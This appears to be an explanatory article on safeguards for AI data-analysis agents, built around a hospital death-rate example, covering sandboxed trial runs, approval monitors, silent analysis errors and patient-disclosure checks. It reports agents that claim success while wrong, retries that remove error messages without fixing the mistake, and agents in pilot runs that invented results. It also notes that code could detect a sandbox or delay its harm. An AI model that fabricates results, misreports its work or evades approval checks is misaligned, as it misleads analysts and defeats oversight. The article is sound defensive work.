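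The main drawback is that the model can't check its own work. An ordinary agent detects that a total came out as zero and tries again, but here the user has to spot the problem and describe it without pasting in any data. The software can return error messages to help the model repair a failed program, but these may quote the value that caused the failure. The implementation by Pawlak and colleagues returns syntax errors to the model automatically, but errors and logs from running the program reach it only if the application passes them on. The design is also unsuitable for work that requires reading the data, such as summarising doctors' notes.

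The user can keep the program and run it on next month's data without calling the model. Before running it, the software checks that the new data still has the columns the program needs. It doesn't detect a change in what a column means, such as costs that now appear in thousands of dollars.

The metadata design protects the data only from the model. The program still has access to every row, so it needs a sandbox and a read-only account as much as any other code.

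### Allowing only predefined tools

A stricter design limits the model to predefined tools instead of running code it writes. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 tools, each of which performs one small operation, such as filtering rows or calculating an average. The tools can read a data file but not change it. A tool that produces a new table saves it to a temporary file and returns only the file's name to the model. The researchers also removed tools that would show individual rows and cut long error messages to 500 characters.

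In the hospital example, the agent could not overwrite the source table or contact a web service, because none of its tools can do either. Reviewing 100 small functions once is much more practical for a hospital than reviewing every script an agent might write.

K and colleagues measured how much this reduces models' capability. They wrote questions about 114 public data files and had 15 open models answer them, first by writing Python and then by calling the tools one at a time. The table shows the share of questions that the best model, gpt-oss-120b, answered correctly.

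| Questions | Python | Predefined tools |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (484) | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Medium (369) | 98.4% | 89.2% |
| Hard (1,210) | 94.0% | 69.6% |

The tools barely reduced accuracy on easy questions, such as finding the maximum of a column for one country. On hard questions, they raised the share of wrong answers from 6.0% to 30.4%. Smaller models lost even more accuracy, with Qwen3-30B-A3B falling from 81.6% to 50.7% on the hard questions.

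The number of steps is probably a large part of the reason. The best models needed about 16 tool calls or more for a hard question. If each call had an independent 98% chance of being right and the model never corrected a mistake, it would get all 16 right only 72% of the time. Accuracy with the tools also fell, from 69.6% to 61.0%, when the questions named columns slightly differently from the file, for example "patient age" for `patient_age`.

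The comparison somewhat favours Python. The researchers kept only questions for which at least four of five models wrote working Python programs and all the working programs gave the same answer. They didn't establish that the tools could answer all of these questions. When given the correct Python solution as a hint, two leading models together answered 85.1% of the hard questions using the tools, so some of the rest may need a tool that doesn't exist. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap since 2025.

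Predefined tools don't remove the risk of disclosure either, because their results go to the model. If the agent filters the admissions to one patient and calculates the average blood pressure, it gets that patient's reading. K and colleagues acknowledge that many queries together can reveal sensitive information, and recommend running the model locally for highly confidential data.

Predefined tools suit a hospital that produces the same kinds of tables every month, but they work less well for exploratory work, which often requires operations that nobody anticipated.

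### Approving an observed effect

An agent that keeps the freedom to write code can run it provisionally, so that the approver judges what the code did. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) describes a system called Caper that does this for shell commands:

1. *Snapshot.* Caper saves the state of the sandbox that contains the project.
2. *Trial run.* It runs the command once with the network off and holds back the output. Tracing software records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts.
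3. *Effects report.* Caper reduces this record to a short list of consequences. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record. For small text files, it shows the changed content.
4. *Decision.* A separate model reads the user's request, the session so far, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow the effects.
5. *Commit or rollback.* If the model allows them, Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

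An approved command therefore runs only once, which matters when an analysis takes an hour. In the tests, the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command, and the model's decision took a median of 3.2 seconds.

The researchers compared Caper with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The first set, SABER, contains 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way to meet a reasonable request can cause harm. The second, YoloFS-Ext, contains 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking the twin is a false positive. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm under each of the main systems.

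| System | SABER | Hidden harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

None of the six existing systems did better than 14.8% on SABER or 35.3% on hidden harm. These figures don't describe the commercial products as customers use them, because every run used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, and both Caper and auto mode used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna to make decisions instead of the model Anthropic uses. The fairest comparison is between the two systems inside Claude Code, which had the same agent and approving model. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on the hidden-harm tasks.

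The researchers built the hidden-harm tasks themselves, around the weakness Caper addresses. They also corrected SABER's scoring after finding errors in it. The correction didn't change the ranking. Under the original scoring, Caper's rate was 9.0% and the next best existing system's was 16.0%.

In another experiment, the researchers tested what observing the effects contributes by giving the same approving model different information about the hidden-harm tasks.

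| Information besides the command | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When a model only predicted the effects, the system prevented at least as much harm but also blocked most of the harmless commands. Observing the effects lets the approver stop blocking commands out of suspicion, but it can't make up for poor judgment. With a weaker approving model, the effects report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

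The 1.0% represents one of 102 twins, so it isn't a general false-positive rate. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% when nothing needed approval. Some of those blocks were surely correct, but Caper also seems to have prevented some useful work.

Caper did no better than auto mode at preventing data destruction. In SABER's data-destruction tasks, 14.3% ended in harm with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task. Caper's overall advantage came from reducing other harms, such as tampering with code and leaking information, so that advantage may not extend to an agent that mostly works with tables.

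YoloFS, the file system proposed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, also holds changes in a staging area. It shows them to the agent after each command and leaves the final review to the user. In the hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. These results show that an agent is an unreliable judge of its own side effects, though the test didn't include the user's review, which might have caught some of the harm.

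### Trying the overwrite in a transaction

Databases have a similar mechanism, the transaction, which groups several statements so that the database keeps all of their changes or none. In the hospital example, step 3 replaces the admissions table with the reduced one from step 2. The software could try this in a transaction (the comments show the results):

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions;   -- 48000
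DELETE FROM admissions;
INSERT INTO admissions SELECT * FROM admissions_reduced;
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions;   -- 42000
ROLLBACK;
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions;   -- 48000
```

Before the rollback, the software can report that the source table would lose 6,000 rows. The analyst asked for a death rate, which doesn't require deleting any rows, so a person or a model can easily see the problem. Other users see 48,000 rows throughout, because PostgreSQL doesn't show them uncommitted changes.

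A row count alone would miss some damage. If the agent filled the missing blood-pressure readings with the average, the table would still have 48,000 rows. The report should also compare the columns, which would show the number of missing readings falling from 6,000 to zero. Caper showed a similar weakness with overwritten files when the researchers removed the changed content from its reports. Harm in the hidden-harm tasks rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, and the increase came entirely from overwrites.

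The software, not the agent, has to control the final commit. An agent's script that opens its own connection can commit the change before anyone sees a report, so the agent's account should have no permission to write outside the controlled transaction. Some databases, such as MySQL, also commit automatically when a statement creates or drops a table, while PostgreSQL can roll back most such statements.

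An open transaction may also prevent other users from changing the affected rows while the overwrite waits for a decision. If the analyst might take an hour to answer, the hospital should test the overwrite on a copy instead.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback works only until the commit. After that, the hospital needs a backup, stored where the agent's credentials don't give access to it.

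A rollback also restores only the system that took the snapshot or opened the transaction. It won't recall an email, reverse a change in another company's database or cancel a job that the code started on another server. A trial run is a single observation, and the Caper paper warns that a program could detect the sandbox or delay its harm until a later run. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to Caper in this way.

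Most importantly, a rollback can't retrieve data that has already left the system. If the trial run of the hospital's script sends postcodes to the outside web service, the service has them, even if the approver rejects the script and the software restores every table. Caper therefore turns off the network before the trial run. The transfer then fails, and the effects report lists the attempted connection and the files the script had read. If the hospital decides the transfer is legitimate, it has to run that step again with the network on, and that run can't be a trial because the transfer can't be undone.

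The approval step can itself expose private data. Caper's reports can include changed lines from small text files, and its approving model also receives output from earlier commands. If a file lists hospital admissions, those lines could be patients' records. A hospital that keeps its data away from outside models would have to run the approving model on its own computers or limit the reports to counts.

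## Code that runs safely but gives a wrong answer

A sandbox, a read-only account and a trial run can protect every table in the hospital and still leave the analyst with the wrong death rate. In step 2 of the hospital example, the agent drops the 6,000 admissions that lack a blood-pressure reading. The code could be as short as this:

```python
complete = admissions.dropna()
complete.groupby("ward")["died"].mean()
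```

By default, `dropna()` removes every row that has a missing value in any column. The agent can therefore exclude admissions that lack a blood pressure reading without mentioning blood pressure in its code. The code removes the rows only from the agent's working copy in memory, not from the source table. It sends no data anywhere and finishes without an error.

### From 5.0% to 3.6%

| | Deaths | Admissions | Death rate |
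|---|---|---|---|
| All admissions | 2,400 | 48,000 | 5.0% |
| Dropped by the agent | 900 | 6,000 | 15.0% |
| Kept by the agent | 1,500 | 42,000 | 3.6% |

The agent dropped one in eight admissions, and these included three in eight of the deaths. If the readings had been missing at random, about 5% of the dropped admissions would have ended in death, and the calculated death rate would have stayed close to 5.0%. Whether `dropna()` does harm depends on why the readings are missing, which can't be determined from the code.

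The analyst asked for rates by ward, and the same line of code can reverse the ranking of wards. In this invented example, ward A takes more emergency patients, and its staff often have no time to record blood pressure.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among all admissions | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 240 of 4,000 (6%) |
| Deaths among admissions without a reading | 300 of 2,000 | None missing |
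| Deaths among the rest | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 240 of 4,000 (6%) |

Ward A has the higher death rate, but the agent's table shows it as the safer ward.

Suppose the analyst has to approve this code before it runs. The code reads a table that the analyst is allowed to read and prints one number per ward. If the numbers turn out to be wrong, the analyst can discard them and run something else. If the analyst is deciding only whether the code may run, there is no reason to refuse.

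Automatic checks are unlikely to stop it either. A rule against `dropna()` would interrupt a large share of ordinary data cleaning. Claude Code's block list doesn't cover dropped rows, and a report of the code's effects would list no changed files or attempted connections.

An analyst who knows why the readings are missing might still object, but the objection would be about whether the code does what the user requested, not whether it is safe to run. The analyst can check that after the code has run, because running it causes no damage.

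### Common forms

*Dropped rows* can also come from a join, which combines two tables by matching values in a shared column. An inner join keeps only rows whose value appears in both tables. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose inner join ran successfully but lost a whole year of data.

*Duplicated records* are the reverse problem. Suppose the patients in 12,000 of the hospital's admissions moved between two wards, and a table of ward stays has two rows for each of those admissions. If the agent joins the two tables and counts the rows, it gets 60,000 admissions instead of 48,000. If 1,200 of the moved patients died, it also counts 3,600 deaths, and the death rate becomes 6.0%. (These counts are invented.) A join with no matching condition is worse, because it pairs every row of one table with every row of the other. One agent in *Fail Loudly* combined two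 top-five rankings this way and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

*Shifted columns* put correct values under the wrong headings. In *AI Generated Code Looked Right, but the Data Was Wrong*, Płoński (2026) tested his company's data agent on a diabetes dataset. Because of an extra comma in the file, the software treated the first value in each row as a row label and moved the other values one column to the left. The first patient's glucose level, 148, then appeared as her number of pregnancies. The code was an ordinary `read_csv()` call that Płoński would probably have written himself.

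Code can calculate a rate with the *wrong denominator*. If the agent divides the hospital's 2,400 deaths by the 45,600 admissions that patients survived, instead of by all 48,000 admissions, it gets a death rate of 5.3% instead of 5%.

*An unsuitable test* is a statistical test that does not fit the data. To find out whether a drug lowered blood pressure, for example, an analyst should compare each patient's readings before and after treatment. A test for two separate groups does not use this pairing and can miss a real change.

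A table with 148 pregnancies gives itself away, but 3.6%, 5.3% and 6.0% are all believable death rates.

### Error rates of data-analysis agents

Yan and colleagues measured silent errors in seven agents, including their own, RADAR. The agents attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks covering mixed collections of files, data cleaning and modelling, and financial data. The researchers then sorted the runs that scored zero into normal-looking wrong answers and other failures. The table compares RADAR with DS-STAR, the existing agent with the fewest failures of these two kinds.

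| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 (38.4%) | 289 (27.4%) |
| No answer delivered | 84 (8.0%) | 24 (2.3%) |

Silent errors outnumbered missing answers by about five to one with DS-STAR and twelve to one with RADAR. An agent that almost always returns an answer can therefore look more dependable than it is. The most common mistake was choosing the wrong scope or selection of data, which affected 17.6% of the answers DS-STAR delivered and 15.6% of RADAR's. Dropping the hospital's incomplete rows is a mistake of this kind.

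These rates come from hard test questions and a fairly cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they aren't the error rate for an average request. The audit also left out answers that earned partial credit, some of which were presumably wrong in ways that would matter to a user. On one of the benchmarks, KramaBench, RADAR scored 0.723 with DeepSeek's model and 0.738 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Human experts scored 0.768, so these tasks are hard for people too.

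Error rates are much lower on easier questions. In the 2025 tests by K and colleagues, the best open model got 6.0% of the hard questions wrong when it wrote Python, but the researchers had kept only questions on which several models agreed. The gap between 6% and 38% comes largely from the choice of questions. A hospital that wants to know its own error rate would have to test the agent on past analyses with known answers.

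Even a correct number can come from the wrong analysis. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) asked models to write programs that simulate electricity networks, and compared each answer with a reference value. They then checked whether the programs with matching answers had carried out the request.

The clearest comparison covers 170 pairs of accepted programs, each pair written by the same model for the same task. A baseline method gave the model only its error messages, while the researchers' full method also supplied relevant documentation and more targeted repairs. The requested analysis was performed by 65.9% of the baseline programs and 87.6% of the full-method programs. In a broader sample of accepted answers from the full method with open models, an estimated 81.5% came from the requested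 analysis, so almost one accepted answer in five came from the wrong analysis.

Those programs had simulated the wrong network, left out a requested change, or read the result from the wrong column. The mistake presumably had little effect on that number, but it could have a large effect when someone runs the same program on next month's data. Users of a data agent also rarely have a reference value, so they can't even apply the numerical check that these programs passed.

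Automatic retries may make silent errors more common. When Wu and colleagues let models repair failed programs, the share that ran rose faster than the share that gave the right answer, and many repaired programs returned something other than the requested quantity. Most data agents retry the same way. The repair can remove an error message that would have alerted the analyst without correcting the underlying misunderstanding.

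### Whether analysts notice

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television company's sales. The participants couldn't program and read only a plain-language account of each analysis. Virk and Liu encouraged careful reading by warning on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, requiring participants to first restate the method in their own words, and paying the best three performers a bonus worth 75% of the basic pay.

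The participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Many of these could be spotted without technical knowledge. For example, most participants didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks left out holidays. They were better at spotting a faulty step than a missing one. This is a problem for the hospital, because an account of the death rates might not mention the excluded patients.

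People who can see the code are somewhat better at judging whether an answer is right. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 90 people whose jobs involve data analysis each rated ten statements about an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). (An example of an event sequence is the series of pages a shopper visits.) Four of the statements were wrong. In one, the code left out an age filter, so a figure for all customers appeared as the figure for those aged 45 to 70.

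The table shows the average ratings from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) for three groups of 30.

| Shown with the statement | Six correct statements | Four wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The steps of the analysis, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

When shown no explanation, people rated the wrong statements as more accurate than the correct ones. When shown the code, they trusted the correct statements more but were, on average, neutral about the wrong ones. They also rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80, although four of its ten statements were false. Just over half of this group had little or no coding experience, so professional programmers might do better.

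The strong result in the last row shows that people believe a red warning. It does not show how often software would put the warning in the right place, because the researchers had marked the errors themselves.

Scientists working on their own data have more knowledge to check results against. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own images of tissue. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work, drawing on what they knew about the tissue. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran. The agents produced 75 charts and other views, none interactive, and four of the biologists switched to a separate image viewer, 17 times in total. One needed 24 minutes to get a working view after the first attempt failed.

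These biologists clearly wanted to check the work, and much of the difficulty was in getting suitable evidence. Hugie and colleagues did not plant errors, so we can't tell from their study how many mistakes the biologists missed.

Earlier research found similar habits. Hugie and colleagues cite a study in which 22 analysts used views of the data to assess both the procedure and the result. According to *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), more experienced analysts checked more explicitly, for example by deciding what a table should look like and then checking it. An analyst who expects 48,000 admissions will notice a count of 42,000 if it is shown anywhere.

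Looking at results can work better than automatic monitoring. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an eight-week case study of one agent system, reports that user observation revealed 70% of the known silent failures. The operator may have been unusually attentive, and the study could count only failures that somebody found.

### Review in small steps

Posit designed Databot, an agent for exploring data, around frequent review. Altman (2025), in *Introducing Databot*, calls its cycle the WEAR loop:

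1. *Write.* Databot writes a short piece of R or Python and displays it.
2. *Execute.* The code runs, and both the user and Databot receive the output.
3. *Analyze.* Databot comments on the output and may repeat the cycle if the next step is obvious.
4. *Regroup.* Databot suggests three to five next steps and waits for the user to choose one or type another.

The pause comes after the code has run, when the user has a result to examine. Altman writes that the code runs automatically, but two weeks earlier Rohrbaugh (2025) wrote in *Responsible by Design* that it runs "after approval". The difference matters little for silent errors, because an approver has no reason to block a call to `dropna()`.

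In the hospital example, the loop would ideally stop after the rows disappeared and before the agent calculated any rates, so that the analyst could ask why the table had shrunk. Whether it stops there depends on how much the model does in one turn. Altman advised against Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it did far too much before returning control. But many short turns could bring back approval fatigue.

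Small steps remain a recommendation, as Altman reports no test of whether Databot's users catch more errors, and Posit is now replacing Databot with Posit Assistant. The nearest evidence comes from Virk and Liu, who rewrote their explanations as clearly separated steps for a second group. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw the stepwise version noticed this, compared with five of the ten who saw the original. The difference could be due to chance because the groups were so small, and the new layout did not make a comparable difference to how often people noticed the other flaws. When the researchers added alternative methods to each step, only four of nine people noticed the untested prices.

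### Checks on counts and values

Some silent errors become loud if the software compares the data before and after each step. Two lines would do this for the hospital:

```python
assert len(complete) == len(admissions)
assert complete["died"].sum() == admissions["died"].sum()
```

An `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false. Here the first line would stop it because there are 42,000 rows instead of 48,000. Without that line, the second would stop it because there are 1,500 deaths instead of 2,400. The death count is more informative because losing three eighths of the deaths clearly matters, while losing an eighth of the rows might not.

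Different checks catch different errors:

| Error | Row count | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped rows | Falls from 48,000 to 42,000 | Looks normal |
| Duplicated records | Rises from 48,000 to 60,000 | Looks normal |
| Shifted columns | Unchanged | Shows 148 pregnancies |
| Wrong denominator | Unchanged | Looks normal |
| Unsuitable test | Unchanged | Looks normal |

Neither check catches the last two errors, because the data are fine and the mistake lies in the method.

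Researchers have tested automatic checks more directly than the other remedies. RADAR records the size, columns and values of each table and compares the agent's next operation with that record. For example, if a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the actual values. It also rejects joins without a matching condition between multi-row tables, unless the agent explicitly requests every combination of rows.

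Turning off these checks, along with their feedback and repairs, raised RADAR's silent errors from 289 to 377. Turning off its initial search through the source files instead raised them to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR's 405. Checks evidently depend on good information about the data. The full system reduced errors in transforming data from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, but errors in selecting data fell by only two percentage points.

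The hospital's error falls in that weak spot. Code that removes rows with a missing reading uses a real column, involves no join and leaves plenty of rows, so none of the rejection rules Yan and colleagues describe would stop it. Software can check that an analysis of deaths includes every admission only after someone has decided that it should.

Such checks also raise false alarms. To average blood pressure, an analyst has to leave out missing readings, but the first `assert` line would stop a program that correctly does so. Wu and colleagues reran power-system programs with five automatic checks, which caught about nine in ten of the analyses that were wrong despite giving matching answers. Fewer than half of the flags marked real errors, so the researchers recommend using the flags to decide what an expert reviews first.

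Another approach is to make the agent measure its result before it claims success. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested this on agents that design mechanical parts by writing code. Agents that made a single attempt claimed to have finished 98% of the time, and 14.1% of attempts were silently wrong. When the software required measurements before a claim of success, silent failures fell to 3.2%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the requirement itself, because agents with the same feedback but without the requirement had 14 silent failures in 156 attempts, compared with 5 for agents with it. These agents could check their measurements against the exact dimensions in a design brief, but a request for death rates doesn't include the expected number of admissions.

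### Independent re-analysis

A second analyst who works from the request without seeing the first analyst's code might keep all 48,000 admissions and get 5.0%. The difference from the first analyst's 3.6% would lead someone to compare the two programs and find the missing rows.

Agents can repeat an analysis cheaply. RADAR completed the 104 KramaBench tasks for $1.16 in model charges, or about one cent each, and took an average of 89 seconds per task. Five runs of an analysis would cost far less than paying an analyst for an hour.

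In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four models analyse three datasets in 4,946 separate runs. Each run had to test a stated hypothesis and estimate a quantity the researchers had defined in advance. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of the runs. Even the analyses it accepted disagreed about the direction of the effect.

Human experts also disagree. Bertran and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 29 teams studied whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Two analyses can therefore disagree because they use different defensible methods, so disagreement does not prove that either contains an error.

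Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they can all make the same mistake. If five agents all begin with `dropna()`, they will all report the same wrong death rate of 3.6%. Bertran and colleagues found that analytic choices varied systematically between models, so using different models should help expose a shared habit. The hospital should also define the death rate in advance as deaths divided by all admissions. Otherwise, some of the disagreement will come from agents using different definitions.

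Rerunning an agent takes little effort, so an analyst may also be tempted to repeat the analysis until it produces a welcome answer. When Bertran and colleagues changed the models' instructions from sceptical to strongly confirmation-seeking, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Reporting every run would make such selection visible. The experiment measured how much analyses vary but didn't test how often a second analysis uncovers a mistake in the first, so re-analysis is still mostly a recommended rather than tested check on silent errors.

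### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model can look for problems that nobody has written a check for. Płoński's data agent sends the output of each step back to a model to examine. In the diabetes example, the model flagged the high average number of pregnancies and the empty last column as signs of misaligned data. This is a single case reported by the product's maker, and the impossible values were easy to see.

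DS-STAR uses a model to check its plans against the code and results as it works, but it still produced 405 silent errors in 1,054 tasks. A model that reviews an analysis may accept a misinterpretation of the request that led to a wrong answer.

Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor more information, including the code and intermediate outputs from the complete record of each run, so it could compare the reported numbers with what the code had produced. That comparison matters because some agents in the pilot runs had invented their results or recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor rejected a third of the runs, so it did not simply approve everything, but that figure does not establish its accuracy without a count of the bad analyses it accepted and the good ones it rejected.

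Charts may be a poor basis for this kind of review. *Agents for correct, transparent, and reproducible data analysis* (Couch and Altman, 2026) found that models can read plots well enough but tend to report the pattern they expect. Posit built a test called BluffBench to study the problem. A reviewer given a bar chart of ward death rates and the agent's statement that ward A is the safest could easily repeat that statement. If it instead received the number of admissions and deaths at each step, without the agent's conclusion, it would at least have the figures that show 900 deaths are missing.

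Evidence on all these safeguards is likely to improve. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources on programming through ordinary-language requests. It found little evidence about particular kinds of task, including data work, and listed evaluating safeguards among the work still to do.

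## Sensitive data and the checking of results before release

Data about identifiable people has to be checked before it reaches anyone new, because a disclosure cannot be undone. A hospital can correct a wrong death rate after publishing it, but it cannot take back an analysis that reveals a particular patient died, or a patient record passed to an outside company. The check has to cover what the data contains as well as the code, because code that looks harmless can print a diagnosis.

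### Approved code and the model's provider

Suppose the hospital analyst asks why so many blood-pressure readings are missing. The agent proposes this line of code, and the analyst approves it:

```python
admissions[admissions["systolic_bp"].isna()].head()
```

The line of code prints the first five admissions that have no reading, including the patients' postcodes and whether they died. It changes nothing, contacts no website and names no patient, but the records it prints go to the company that runs the model, as all output does. The analyst sees them at about the same time, too late to stop them from being sent.

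Pawlak and colleagues note that the usual design of such agents doesn't limit how much of the data the model may receive. Approving the code therefore doesn't determine who sees the data. To control that, the software would have to hold back the output after the code runs until the analyst gives a second approval, or never send outputs to the model, as in the metadata-only design.

Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests, but the agent can read files in its working folder without approval. If `admissions.csv` is in that folder, patients' records can reach the provider without any approval request. A hospital could keep its data elsewhere and turn on a setting that restricts reads outside the working folder. A shell command that tries to read such a file then triggers an approval request, even in auto mode, provided the software recognises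 what the command does. A sandbox that enforces the same limit is more dependable.

Reviewing only the agent's final answer doesn't solve the problem either. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) found in *Accessed, never disclosed* that some medical agents fetch patient identifiers they don't need and often leave them out of the answer.

### Agreements with the provider

Couch and Altman think that hiding data from the model is generally the wrong approach. An assistant that can't see the data does its job badly, and a model that can run any code can usually find a way to inspect a file. They compare hiding the data to hiring a financial adviser and then hiding your bank accounts. Instead, they recommend choosing a provider whose contract specifies how long the provider keeps data, whether it sells the data or trains models on it, and which security standards it meets.

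In November 2025, when customers' software sent data to Anthropic's models, Anthropic by default deleted it within 30 days and didn't train on it. Some customers can get a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store the data except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Their argument about usefulness is good, but it assumes that the analyst is free to share the data. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, point out that data agreements often prohibit sending individual records to outside cloud services, even when researchers may keep the data on their own computers. An analyst bound by such an agreement would break it by sending those records to a cloud model, however strong the provider's privacy terms are.

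It isn't always obvious what counts as sharing data. *MedAgentGym* (2025), a training environment for agents that analyse medical data, bans transfers of confidential patient data to third parties, including online services, citing an agreement with PhysioNet, which distributes hospital records for research. Its developers say they opted out of human review in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to keep Microsoft from accessing the data. They evidently considered a cloud service acceptable under some conditions, but a hospital's lawyers might disagree.

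The model's provider may not be the only company that handles users' data. During the private beta test of Posit Assistant, Anthropic processed users' data under a zero data retention agreement, but Posit collected logs of their conversations to improve the product. A hospital that checked only Anthropic's terms would have missed these logs. Posit advised testers not to work with sensitive data.

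### Trusted research environments

Health services and statistical agencies needed ways to let outsiders analyse confidential records long before AI agents existed. Their main solution is the trusted research environment, a secure system where approved researchers analyse sensitive data and only checked results can leave. Nixon and colleagues describe these environments as the default way to access data such as electronic health records.

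Many of them follow a framework called the Five Safes. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes the framework's principles, which the table applies to the hospital example.

| Principle | Requirement | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Researchers have training and authorisation | The analyst takes a course before getting an account |
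| Safe projects | The project has approval and uses the data appropriately | A panel agrees to a study of death rates by ward |
| Safe data | Researchers get only the data they need, without direct identifiers | The table has no names or postcodes |
| Safe settings | Data can enter and leave only through approved channels | The analyst works on a remote desktop without open internet access |
| Safe outputs | Results don't reveal anything about an individual | Staff check the table before the analyst can take it away |

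The safe-data and safe-settings rules would each stop step 4, the transfer of postcodes, without anyone having to review the code.

A cloud-based agent is hard to use in this system because every output it sends to the model would leave the environment before staff had checked it. This would bypass the safe-outputs principle dozens of times in one analysis. The model therefore has to run inside the environment, or in another setting that the data's owner has approved for the same records.

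The output check is slow and expensive. Two expert members of staff typically check each output, according to *SACRO*, a project page from DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data. In the project's final report, *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, Smith, Albashir and colleagues call this stage a major bottleneck. Agents could make the bottleneck worse, since they produce tables much faster than people can check them.

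### The small-cell rule

Checkers look for results that reveal something about a person, even when a table contains no names. The most common rule sets a minimum number of people for each cell in the table. Preen and colleagues' software uses 10 by default, but each environment can set its own minimum.

In step 5 of the hospital example, the agent prints a table in which one cell counts only two patients. Suppose the table includes these rows (the wards and figures are invented):

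| Ward | Admissions | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 5,200 | 286 | 5.5% |
| Burns | 63 | 2 | 3.2% |

The two deaths in the burns ward fall below the minimum of 10, so the cell fails the check. A relative of one of these patients knows about one death. If another column showed that both patients were under 30 or had the same infection, the relative would learn the same about the other patient.

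If the analyst hides only the burns ward's 2 deaths, readers can still work out the number by multiplying the ward's 63 admissions by its 3.2% death rate, so the analyst has to hide the rate as well. Readers can also find the number by subtraction if the table gives the hospital's total of 1,500 deaths and the other wards' deaths, which add up to 1,498. To prevent this, the analyst could remove the total, hide a second ward's deaths or, most simply, combine the burns ward with a larger one.

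A zero in a table can reveal as much as a small count such as two. If a table shows that no patients in some group survived, readers know that everyone in the group died. Other zeros are harmless, as in Preen and colleagues' example of a table showing that nobody born without a particular organ had cancer of that organ. A fixed rule against zeros would block that table unnecessarily.

The rule also applies to charts. A histogram is a frequency table in another form, so a bar that represents two patients has the same problem as a table cell with a count of two.

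### One dominant contributor

A cell can include enough people and still reveal a lot about one of them. Suppose the hospital reports the total cost of treating 12 patients, which passes the small-cell rule. The total is £500,000, of which one patient's treatment cost £430,000, a second patient's cost £30,000 and the other ten cost £40,000 together. (These figures are invented.)

The second patient knows their own cost and can subtract it from the total. That leaves £470,000, which is within 10% of the cost of the first patient's treatment.

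Dominance rules catch such cases. One of them, the NK rule, requires the largest few contributions to make up less than a set share of the total. By default, Preen and colleagues' software uses the two largest contributions and a limit of 90%. Here the two largest make up 92%, so the total fails. Another test, the p% rule, checks whether the smaller contributions are big enough to disguise the largest one, and in this example they aren't.

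### Differences between tables

Two tables can each pass every test and still reveal something together. Suppose the analyst releases the agent's original table, discovers the missing admissions and then releases a corrected one. For one ward, the tables contain these invented counts:

| | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original table, without the incomplete records | 310 | 18 |
| Corrected table | 311 | 19 |
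| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Every released count is well above 10, but the difference shows that exactly one patient on the ward had no blood-pressure reading, and that this patient died. Anyone who knows which patient arrived too ill for a reading now knows that patient died.

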